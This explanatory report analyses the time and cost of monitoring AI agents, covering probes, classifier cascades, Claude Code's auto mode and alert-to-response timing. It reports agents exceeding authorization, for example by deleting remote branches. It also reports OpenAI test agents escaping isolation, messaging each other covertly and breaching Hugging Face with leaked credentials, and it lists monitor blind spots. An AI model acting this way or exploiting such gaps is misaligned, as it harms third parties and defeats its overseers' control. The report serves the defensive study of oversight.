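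These figures come from only 24 checks by a monitor that could reason for up to 3,000 tokens. A lower limit would shorten the delay almost in proportion. The same model on the same chip should give a one-word answer in well under a second, though its verdict might be worse. The reasoning model in *AgentBouncer* falls in between, at 3.3 seconds per call, and gives a one-sentence reason and a decision in a fixed format. The same answer can also approve a whole folder, which avoids a second call that would read mostly the same text.

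Running many checks at once reduces the computing time per check but not the wait for results. When Fayyazi and colleagues ran 24 checks together, each used 3.2 seconds of the chip's time instead of 33, because one fetch of the parameters served all 24 answers. But the whole group would occupy a single chip for about 76 seconds. Batching therefore works well for reviewing finished work but poorly for an agent that has to wait for the result.

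A monitor can write even more if it tries to predict where the agent's next moves might lead. Wang and colleagues re-created a monitor of this kind. At each step, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote three possible futures, each two moves long, and then scored them. This added about 6.7 seconds to a step that took the 8-billion-parameter agent 3.9 seconds. The original monitor's specially trained models weren't available, so the comparison covers the method's cost but not its accuracy.

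### Rereading a growing transcript

The monitor's text also gets longer as the agent works. If each of *n* actions adds *k* tokens and the monitor rereads everything before each verdict, it reads

*k* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

In the earlier example of 100 actions with 1,000 tokens each, the total is 5.05 million tokens. Doubling the number of actions raises it to 20.1 million, almost four times as much.

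Most of this work is repetition, and a cache can avoid it. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate results for each token, which the software can keep in memory for the next check. The monitor then processes only the 1,000 new tokens each time, or 100,000 over the whole run. The cache works only if the earlier text stays exactly the same, so engineers put the monitor's instructions and the transcript first, and anything that changes from check to check at the end. If they shorten the transcript differently each time, the model has to reprocess everything from the first change onward.

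A cache reduces the computing needed for old text but doesn't eliminate it, because the model still compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, each comparison takes about 524,000 operations. Once the transcript reaches about 30,000 tokens, the comparisons for each new token take as many operations as the calculations with the model's parameters. The cache also takes up about 13 gigabytes of memory for 100,000 tokens, nearly as much as the model itself. A company that monitors thousands of agents can't keep all of these caches on its chips. If an agent spends 20 minutes running tests, its monitor's cache may have been deleted by the next action.

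A monitor that runs on a different model from the agent can't use the agent's cache, because the stored results work only with the model that computed them. The monitor therefore has to read everything at least once. A probe on the agent's own model avoids this extra reading because the agent has already done it.

Caching doesn't reduce the time a monitor spends generating text. In tests by Fayyazi and colleagues, caching cut the monitor's operations by roughly 40% to 50%, and most of the remaining operations were reasoning. At 1,823 tokens per check, the monitor would generate about 182,000 tokens over 100 actions, more than the whole transcript contains. At 33 seconds each, those checks would take 55 minutes.

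### From one check to a whole task

*AgentBouncer* reports how much time and money a monitor added on 85 coding tasks without attacks. The agent alone took 60 seconds and cost just under one cent per task. With the monitor, a task took 108 seconds, or 79% longer, and cost about a third of a cent more, an increase of 38%.

The monitor checks system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. These requests show what a script does and not just its name, but a single task produces about 28,000 of them. Fixed rules and stored decisions settle all but 7.8 of them on average, and a language model evaluates the rest. The model takes 3.3 seconds per request, which accounts for about 26 of the added seconds. If intercepting the other requests accounts for the remainder, it adds less than a millisecond per request.

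AgentSentinel, a rival system, added 364% to the price and 356% to the duration in the same tests. It makes 63.7 calls to a language model per task, averaging about 0.053 cents and 3.4 seconds per call. Those averages are close to its competitor's, and both systems used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. AgentSentinel adds so much more to the price and duration because it calls the model about eight times as often. Its figures come from the competing system's researchers, who had less reason to tune AgentSentinel well, but a large gap would remain unless they had inflated the number of calls several times over.

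Wrong refusals can cost more than the checks. When Llama Guard 4 checked every tool call, it refused 72% of the harmless ones. The checks cost 0.87 cents per task, and the cost of running the agent rose from 0.95 to 2.02 cents as the agent kept looking for other ways to proceed. It still solved only about 1% of the tasks. AgentSpec, a set of fixed rules, used no model and added no measurable time, but it blocked about a quarter of the harmless calls, including any that ran Python, and the cost of running the agent rose by 12%.

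The probe in *The Agent Knew* also adds time when it flags an action, because the software then adjusts the agent's internal state and has it write the turn again. In a test with planted instructions, Fayyazi and colleagues found that the probe flagged 2.8% of Gemma-4's actions and 16% of gpt-oss's. If rewriting takes as long as an ordinary turn, it adds an average of about 0.25 seconds per action for Gemma-4 and 0.9 seconds for gpt-oss, on top of the check itself, which takes less than a tenth of a second.

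### Why the measurements don't form a ranking

| Source | Check | Setting | Time per check | Agent's own time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayyazi and colleagues | probe, arithmetic only | ordinary processor | 9–19 microseconds | 5.8–30 s per turn |
| Fayyazi and colleagues | probe with an extra pass | H100, one at a time | 0.032–0.097 s | 5.8–30 s per turn |
| Wang and colleagues | probe on changes in state | compressed models on MLX | 0.14–0.56 s | 3.9 s per step (8B model) |
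| *AgentBouncer* | reasoning with a short answer | hosted GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.3 s | 60 s per task |
| Wang and colleagues | simulated next moves | same machine as their probe | 6.7 s | 3.9 s per step (8B model) |
| Fayyazi and colleagues | long reasoning | H100, one at a time | 33 s | 5.8–30 s per turn |

The broad ranking is believable because it follows from how much each monitor reads and writes. Smaller differences mean little. One probe is several times slower than the other, but they ran on different machines. The tenfold difference between the two reasoning monitors reflects the model, the hardware and the permitted length of reasoning, so it doesn't show that one design is more efficient.

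The percentages are even harder to compare. The agents in *The Agent Knew* used simulated tools that respond immediately, so a 33-second check after a 5.8-second turn makes the run almost seven times as long. If each action also started a real test suite that ran for a minute, the same check would make the run only 50% longer.

None of these measurements holds accuracy constant. A monitor that approved everything would rank first on speed, so the measurements don't show whether the monitors that use little time and computing catch enough problems.

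### When blocking saves time

A check can also shorten a task by blocking a wrong step, since an agent often spends the next several steps dealing with the consequences. In the airline tasks, He and colleagues measured a median of about 1 second per step with their rule monitor and 2.5 seconds without it. The slowest steps took about 9 seconds with the monitor and 15 seconds without it. The difference in total time grew as tasks got longer.

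The effect on price was less consistent. Adding the monitor lowered the average cost of an airline task from 14.9 to 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it from 12.0 to 13.4 cents with Gemini 3 Flash. The full SOTERIA system also writes a plan and verifies it before the agent acts, which costs much more than checking the rules. The system makes a new plan each time the customer replies, so an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents under the full system, compared with 3.1 cents with no safeguards.

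On file-handling tasks, which need only one plan, the full system cost less than running without safeguards for all four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the cost per task fell from 97 to 43 cents. Part of that saving came from the agent completing fewer tasks, 18.6% instead of 30.2%. But the cost per completed task also fell, from about $3.22 to $2.32.

Whether a check saves time overall depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how much time they waste:

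time saved per action = time saved by blocking mistakes − time lost to wrong refusals − time per check

Suppose that 2 of every 100 actions are mistakes, that each mistake wastes 30 seconds more if it goes ahead than if the monitor refuses it, and that the monitor catches 90% of them. The monitor then saves 54 seconds per 100 actions. If it also refuses 1% of the harmless actions, and the agent needs 10 seconds to recover from each refusal, about 10 seconds are lost. That leaves a saving of 44 seconds before counting the checks themselves, so the monitor shortens the task only if each check takes less than 0.44 seconds. Fixed rules and most probes are fast enough. A 3.3-second check on every action would take 330 seconds to save 44, so it would be worth using only if it prevented enough harm to justify the delay.

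## Running the expensive check only on suspicious cases

If a fast monitor passed only five of the 100 actions in that example to the 3.3-second check, the slow checks would take 16.5 seconds instead of 330, and the whole task would take less time. But the slow monitor can only catch bad actions that the fast one passes to it, so a cascade can save most of the checking time and still catch a smaller share of bad actions than running the slow check on every action.

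### What two stages cost

For a cascade with two stages,

average cost per case = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost

The formula works for money, computing or waiting time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that fits it well. The first classifier uses about a third as much computing as the second and escalates about 10% of the traffic to it. If the second uses 1 unit per case, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, 57% less than running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 / 0.43, or 77%, of the computing, which matches the share the paper reports.

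With these numbers, halving the first stage's cost would cut the total cost by 38%, while halving the escalation rate would cut it by only 12%.

The escalation rate depends mostly on harmless cases. With *b* for the base rate, and *r* and *f* for the first stage's recall and false positive rate,

escalation rate = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a first stage with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate escalates 10.008% of actions, and almost all of the escalated actions are false alarms. *StepShield* (2026) applies the cost formula to agents, with fixed rules as a free first stage and a language model that costs 0.03 cents per step as the second. The model judged 25.1% of steps when 1% were harmful, and 26.9% when 20% were. In both cases the cascade cost about 8 cents per 1,000 steps, roughly three quarters less than the 30 cents it would cost to run the model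 on every step.

*FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for financial agents, adds up the risk scores of the most recent steps and uses the total to send the next step to either a cheap judge or an expensive one, never both. The average cost is then (1 − *e*) × cheap + *e* × expensive, where *e* is the share of steps sent to the expensive judge. At Anthropic's prices, that would be 0.40 units instead of 0.43. The saving is small, and the expensive judge can no longer use the cheap judge's assessment of the same step.

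### From 23.7% overhead to about 1%

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how far these costs can fall over several versions. They guard a chatbot rather than an agent, and block answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

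*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier on the user's request and another on the reply. The second scores the reply token by token, so it can stop the model mid-sentence. An early prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version, from January 2025, used smaller classifiers. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers calculated this estimate by applying per-token costs to a sample of real traffic and assuming that the classifiers would make good use of caching.

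Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the request. This took more compute because a larger model now had to read every reply. Next they added the first stage described above, which uses less compute. Finally, they replaced that first stage with a probe that reads the guarded model's own activations and adds almost no compute.

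| System | Cost relative to the old design | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

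The cascade accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a newer, better-optimized second-stage model alone would have cut the cost by a factor of three. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The last row follows from the cost formula. In the two-stage cascade, the second stage accounted for 23% of the total cost of 27.8, or 6.4. It handled a tenth of the traffic, so running it on everything would have cost about 64. The probe adds almost no cost and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the combined cost is about 5.5% of 64, or 3.5.

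This 3.5% is a share of the old classifiers' cost. To get the overhead on the chatbot, it has to be multiplied by what the old classifiers added:

3.5% × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Multiplying the 23.7% figure gives only an approximate result, because that figure comes from an earlier chatbot with slightly different classifiers. The overhead percentage also shrinks when the guarded model is more expensive, even if the classifiers stay the same.

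Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the old design had improved by the time of the version in the table, which refused only 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that version, the reduction is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade before it.

The last two columns come from tests in which Anthropic paid people to get forbidden answers out of the chatbot. A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The final system has the lowest rate, but the counts are too small to rank the designs. Even if the final system were as weak as the oldest one, testers would find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between tests. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against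 the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the paid program did find such methods against the two-stage cascade, though it took a lot of effort and automated tools. The results give no sign that the cheaper systems are weaker, which is a good outcome for a 96.5% saving.

Part of the reason may be how the final system combines its two stages. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system averages the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%, instead of using the classifier's score alone. In tests on about 7,000 earlier attacks, the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers did, so the average was more accurate than either score. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did. That would be a serious fault in a monitor that refuses requests by itself, but in a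 first stage it only leads to an extra check.

### Trusting the probe when it is sure

In Anthropic's system, the probe can clear an exchange but can't refuse one without the second stage. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) let the probe decide in both directions. They trained their probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above an upper one. It sends only the requests that score in between to a large language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

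Sending the large model only the requests that the probe is unsure about saves money on obvious attacks as well as on obviously harmless requests. It also protects recall, because the large model cannot clear a request that the probe is sure is an attack. However, nothing corrects the probe when it is sure and wrong.

When the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably comes from a setting that sends about 2% of requests to Flash, since by the cost formula sending 8% should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The error bars overlap for most settings, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade roughly matches Flash at a small fraction of the cost.

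The error rate in these comparisons is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure, the probe had an error rate of 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. Both rates are low because the monitors rarely flag ordinary requests, but their miss rates are much higher. Each missed 8.6% of short attack requests, and when the harmful intent emerged over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and Flash 13.5%. The weighting makes sense for a service with millions of harmless users. An operator who worries more about a single missed attack would choose different thresholds and pay for more calls to Flash.

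The probes performed worst on long inputs. The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. If a 500-token harmful request precedes 900,000 tokens of harmless code, it makes up less than 0.1% of the average. This probe missed 99.1% of attacks in long inputs, and a more elaborate design from earlier research missed 87.9%. Such misses are especially bad in a cascade, because the large model never sees inputs that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

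The researchers fixed most of this by averaging scores over ten-token windows and taking the highest average. The probe they selected then missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs. Taking the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to trigger one, and one variant they tried flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. Training an older design on long examples also worked. It missed 1.3% of attacks, but training was 22 times as expensive.

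These probes read what users send to the model, so the results don't carry over directly to agents. Length is probably a problem for agents too, because an agent's record can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens and the harmful step may be a single line.

### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Auto mode applies the same principle to actions, most of which never reach a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design and lists incidents it should prevent. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete a whole group of them from the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

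An agent with that task would probably begin by reading files and searching the code. Tools that can't change anything are on a fixed allowlist and run immediately, as do commands that the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the check, because the user can see them later in the project's history and undo them.

Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier. At its release, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving these out shortens the text and keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, including them made the classifier worse at spotting agents that went too far. Removing the user's messages as well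 gave the fewest misses, but the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier's first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. The command runs unless this stage flags it, in which case the same model processes the same text again with a different final instruction to reason before deciding. Almost all of the text for the second pass is read from the cache, so the extra cost comes mainly from generating the reasoning. For the deletion of remote branches, the reasoning stage should block the command because the request was vague and the damage would be hard to reverse.

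As in Codex's Auto-review, a block doesn't end the task, because the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user which ones they meant. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Without this second chance, even a low false positive rate would end some long tasks unnecessarily. At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions that need checking has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block.

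At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode catches real problems, but false positives at the expected rate could equally explain it.

Anthropic hasn't published how long each stage takes, but a made-up example shows what the user would notice. If the one-token answer takes 0.5 seconds, the reasoning takes 5 seconds, and the filter escalates 8.5% of actions, the average wait is about 0.9 seconds. But more than nine in ten actions take only 0.5 seconds, and the rest take 5.5 seconds.

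The classifier's cost has mattered less to most users since August 2026, when Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its individual and team plans for the classifier's tokens. Anthropic now pays for that computing itself.

### How each stage loses recall

Anthropic measured the errors after each stage on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

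| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful and that the classifier misses them at the same rate as it missed the overeager ones. The filter alone would catch about 9 of them and wrongly block about 850 harmless actions. With the reasoning stage, the classifier would catch about 8 and wrongly block 40. It would therefore let through one more harmful action but wrongly block about 810 fewer harmless ones. Most developers would accept that trade, and they would probably switch off a monitor that blocked one in 12 harmless actions.

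A second stage that only sees flagged actions, and can clear them, can never raise recall. If the first stage clears a harmful action, the second never gets to see it. If the first stage flags one, the second can still let it go. The recalls therefore multiply:

overall recall = share of harmful actions that reach the filter × share of those that it flags × share of flagged ones that the second stage blocks

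This gives 93.4% × 88.9% = 83% for the overeager actions that reached the filter. Anthropic made the filter this cautious because a miss at that point is final, while a false alarm only adds a few seconds of reasoning.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on so few cases. If 9 of 52 actions got through, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A model that reasons about consent can find it where there is none, a mistake that a one-token filter has little opportunity to make if it blocks when in doubt. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no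 wording that helped more than it hurt.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use no checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. The second group may be small, since testers in Anthropic's later study blocked few dangerous commands.

The share of harmful actions that reach the filter can matter more than the errors of either stage. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 scenarios, many of them deliberately vague, in which an agent had to clean up branches and files, cancel jobs or restart services. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (results summarized in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*). Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits that skipped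 the classifier.

Those edits can't explain all the misses. Even if every edit was unauthorized, auto mode still let through 22 of the remaining 49 unauthorized actions, or 45%. That is much worse than Anthropic's 17%, probably because the scenarios were designed to leave the user's wishes unclear, which is where the classifier is weak. A language model also did most of the labeling, humans checked only some of it, and people could reasonably disagree about what a vague request authorizes.

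According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a recent version of Claude Code still lets file operations in the working folder skip the classifier if its other rules allow them. This is sensible for ordinary code because edits are easy to undo. It is riskier if another program acts on the edited file before anyone looks at it, for instance when the file controls a live service.

The classifier has improved since Ji and colleagues tested it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, such as whether code is headed for a public or private destination. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that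 this isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

A weak second stage can clear harmful calls that the first stage caught. *SilentCall* (2026) tests cascades that look for harmful tool calls by models that someone has secretly tampered with. A fast classifier alone caught every harmful call in 4 milliseconds but also flagged 16.35% of the harmless ones. With a 2-billion-parameter model as the second stage, the cascade still caught every harmful call and flagged only 1.73% of the harmless ones, taking an average of 520 milliseconds per call. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model instead, it missed two harmful calls that the classifier had flagged. The average delay may be shorter in normal use, because the test included harmful calls, all of which went to the second stage.

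### A judge for 3% of decisions

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) has the lowest escalation rate of these agent monitors. It checks where the agent got its information, and is designed to catch agents that follow instructions planted in an email or a web page. Planted instructions can use any wording, but the values they supply, such as an account number, must come from a source that an outsider can write to.

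The first layer is a small statistical classifier that runs on an ordinary processor. It uses 17 features of each action, including how many of the action's details came from the user and how many from an untrusted source. Like the Gemini cascade, it allows actions with low scores, blocks those with high scores and escalates the rest. The second layer checks whether sensitive values, such as recipients or account numbers, appeared in earlier harmless runs and come from a trusted source this time. If that check is inconclusive, a language model compares the action with the user's request, which takes 1.2 seconds.

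In tests on seven kinds of agent, the first layer settled 96.1% of decisions, the second 0.8%, and the language model the remaining 3.1%. An average run had two actions to check, and each model check took 1.2 seconds, so the model added about 2 × 3.1% × 1.2 = 0.07 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds if it had judged every action. The full system blocked 96.8% of the attacks and let 96.4% of the harmless runs finish. The language model alone, with carefully tuned instructions, blocked 95.4% and let 98.0% finish. The full system was therefore about as accurate as the model alone and spent about a thirtieth as long waiting for model checks.

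The 0.07-second figure doesn't include the extra tokens the agent uses to state the source of every detail in every tool call, which it has to do whether or not the action is suspicious. Sequeira and colleagues concede that these statements aren't always reliable, although the first layer checks some of them against the original text.

The escalation rate also depends heavily on the agent's task. The language model had to judge 1.0% of decisions for the banking agent and 15.0% for the shopping agent, which often acts on product details from search results. Replacing the statistical classifier with hand-written patterns, which need less training data, raised the overall rate to 31%.

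Results were worse on tasks from two older test collections not used in training. The system still blocked 90.9% of attacks, but it let only 64.4% of harmless runs finish. In many of these tasks, the user tells the agent to take all the details of an action from a file, as in "pay the bill", so legitimate actions look like attacks to a classifier that relies on where the details came from. The language model could have used the request to identify the payment as legitimate, but actions blocked by the first layer never reach it.

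## Checking before, during or after the action

A monitor delays an agent only when the agent has to wait for it. A 3-second check adds 3 seconds if the agent stops for the answer, but no delay if the check runs during a long test suite. Cascades reduce how often slow checks run, while better timing can shorten or eliminate the wait for them. But a verdict that arrives after the action has started may be too late to prevent harm.

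### One step, four timings

Suppose an agent reasons for 4 seconds, then spends 2 seconds writing a tool call. The tool runs for 5 seconds, so the step takes 11 seconds without a monitor. The monitor needs 3 seconds to reach a verdict.

A blocking check has to finish before the action runs. It starts at second 6, when the call is complete, and ends at second 9, so the agent waits the full 3 seconds.

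The check can also start while the agent is still preparing the action. If the monitor begins at second 4, when the reasoning is finished, it has a verdict at second 7 and the agent waits only 1 second:

added waiting = check time − head start (or zero, if the head start is longer)

The drawback is that the monitor judges the action before the agent has written the exact call. An agent that has reasoned about deleting a temporary folder can still write the wrong path. Ordinary software can compare the finished call with what the monitor approved, but any mismatch requires a new check, which the agent has to wait for.

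A third option is to check the output as the model generates it. This requires a monitor that scores text almost instantly, such as an activation probe. If the last score arrives 0.1 seconds after the last token, the action starts at 6.1 seconds.

An after-the-fact check runs while the agent continues working or after it has finished. In the fastest version, the check and the tool both start at second 6, so the agent doesn't wait, but the verdict comes 3 seconds after the action starts.

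| Arrangement | Check runs | Action starts | Waiting per step | Waiting over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking check | 6–9 s | 9 s | 3 s | 300 s |
| Check started during preparation | 4–7 s | 7 s | 1 s | 100 s |
| Check during generation (fast monitor) | 0–6.1 s | 6.1 s | 0.1 s | 10 s |
| After-the-fact check | 6–9 s | 6 s | 0 s | 0 s |

A useful compromise between the first and last rows is to run the action at once but have the software withhold the result from the agent until the check finishes. In this example the tool takes 5 seconds and the check takes 3, so withholding the result adds no waiting. For a 1-second tool it would add 2 seconds. Like any check on a tool's output, this can keep the agent from using the result, but it can't reverse what the tool has done.

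### Keeping up with the model

A monitor that checks output during generation has to process tokens at least as fast as the agent writes them. If the agent writes 50 tokens a second, the monitor has 20 milliseconds for each. A monitor that needs 25 milliseconds falls 5 milliseconds further behind with every token, so after 300 tokens the agent has to wait 1.5 seconds for it to catch up.

Scoring every token also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If each score had an independent 0.01% chance of causing one, a 300-token step would have about a 3% chance. The real figure would be lower because neighboring scores tend to rise and fall together, but a threshold that works for one score per message is probably too sensitive for 300 scores.

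Token-by-token checks suit agents better than chatbots in one respect. When Anthropic's classifiers stop a chatbot mid-sentence, the user may already have read the first half. An agent's tool call has no effect until it is fully written, so the monitor can wait for the last token and still block the whole action. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI uses classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token and escalate anomalies to further automated checks.

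Some developers of voice agents let a check finish after the agent has replied, because callers notice a pause of a second or two, which leaves little time for a careful check. LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails* describes a support line for a ride-sharing service where a small model talks to the caller and a more capable one follows the transcript in the background. Each time the caller speaks, the second model checks the caller's last ten turns for signs of danger, threats or fraud. If it finds any, the software adds an instruction, such as to contact the safety team at once, to the first model's context for its next turn.

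The conversation never pauses, but the correction always comes after the reply the agent is already giving. LiveKit suggests checking every few turns on busy lines to save money, which delays the correction further. The example also monitors only what callers say, so if the agent promised a refund it had no authority to give, the observer wouldn't detect it.

### The race between detection and damage

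An after-the-fact check can still prevent harm if someone or something stops the agent in time:

time to detect + time to respond < time to irreversible damage

Time to detection and time to damage both start at the harmful action, or at the first step of a longer attack. Response time starts at the alert. Suppose an agent deletes a folder in 1 second and a parallel check flags the deletion after 3 seconds. The alert comes 2 seconds too late, even if the response is instantaneous. A more accurate monitor would be just as late, so only a blocking check, or a very fast check during generation, can prevent the deletion.

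A backup allows more time to catch a harmful deletion. If the storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days, the deletion can be undone during that time, so a weekly review is quick enough. The user may still lose whatever changed since the last backup.

Harm can also build up gradually, so that a late response still prevents part of it. If an agent leaks 100 customer records a minute, stopping it after 18 minutes limits the leak to 1,800 records, compared with 144,000 over a full day.

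The time to detect a problem includes the wait before the check begins. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion, according to IT Brief Australia. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its maximum reasoning effort (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*). That setting would be hard to use in a check that must finish before an action can proceed, but these reviews didn't hold up the agents' work.

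The 30 minutes ran from the end of the session, not from the harmful action. If an agent did something harmful ten minutes into a three-hour session, the session would run for another 2 hours and 50 minutes, and the review might not finish until 3 hours and 20 minutes after the action. A person would then still have to look at the case.

OpenAI has since begun checking its agents sooner after they act. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company now runs checks on internal coding agents, and during the training of its most advanced models, at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space. The company is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes, which suggests that some turns last longer than that.

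When checks run at regular intervals, the next check begins, on average, half an interval after a harmful action. If checks come every 30 minutes and take one minute, the average time to detect is 16 minutes and the longest is 31. Checking every 15 minutes cuts the average to 8.5 minutes but requires twice as many checks.

### An intrusion that took days

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards so the tests would measure the models' full ability. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them solve the tests.

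According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents first reached the public internet on July 8, through a flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software packages. On July 10, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could use them. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and took its first steps to contain it on July 20. Detection and response therefore took about 12 days from when the agents first reached the internet, while the serious damage began after about three.

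Business Today reported that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded, multi-layered monitoring switched on. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to the Indian news agency ANI, OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents. That is right if the staff had acted within about 30 hours.

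It is less clear when the "more than 30 hours" began. Agents first reached the internet on July 8, at least 48 hours before July 11, so the figure seems too low if OpenAI counted from then. It fits better with the night of July 9, when an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox also got past OpenAI's network controls. If OpenAI counted from that night, some agents had already been online for about a day.

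The replay also had the advantage of hindsight. OpenAI ran it on an incident it had already studied in detail, after expanding its monitoring in response. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, points out that no independent validation has been published. It also reports that OpenAI's monitors for misbehavior weren't running during the original tests. Switching on those older monitors might have helped too, so the replay is weak evidence that the new ones are better.

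A replay of one attack can't measure false positives either. A single alert after 30 minutes is very useful. But if the same settings produced 500 alerts that day and a person needed ten minutes to review each, reviewing them all would take more than 83 hours, and the alert that mattered could easily wait more than 30 minutes.

A real alert in September is better evidence, because OpenAI didn't know in advance what would happen. During training, a model used a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the live internet from a supposedly isolated environment. According to ANI, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The system still detected the escape only after it had happened. This is also a single success that OpenAI chose to publish, so it can't show how many escapes the monitors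 miss.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to respond | Time to damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion with a parallel check (example) | 3 s | 0 s at best | 1 s |
| Hugging Face intrusion, as it happened | about 11 days | about 1 day | about 3 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion, replay | about 30 min | not tested | over 30 hours after the alert |
| September escape | within 15 min | review began 3 min later | unknown |

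### From an alert to a stop

The replay tested how quickly a monitor would raise an alert, but an earlier episode at OpenAI suggests that responding to one can take much longer. On June 26, agents in a test gained administrator access to the same package service. On June 27, a security tool flagged a scan of the research network for open connections. Staff traced the scan to the test and found that agents were using the package service to leave each other messages. The people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

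The agents continued until the service crashed late on July 4, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. The first alert had taken about a day, and shutting the service down took another eight. Another team had noticed agents leaving messages and getting disallowed internet access around May 26, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI concedes in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

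Time to respond therefore has several parts:

time to respond = noticing the alert + understanding it + deciding to stop + making the stop take effect

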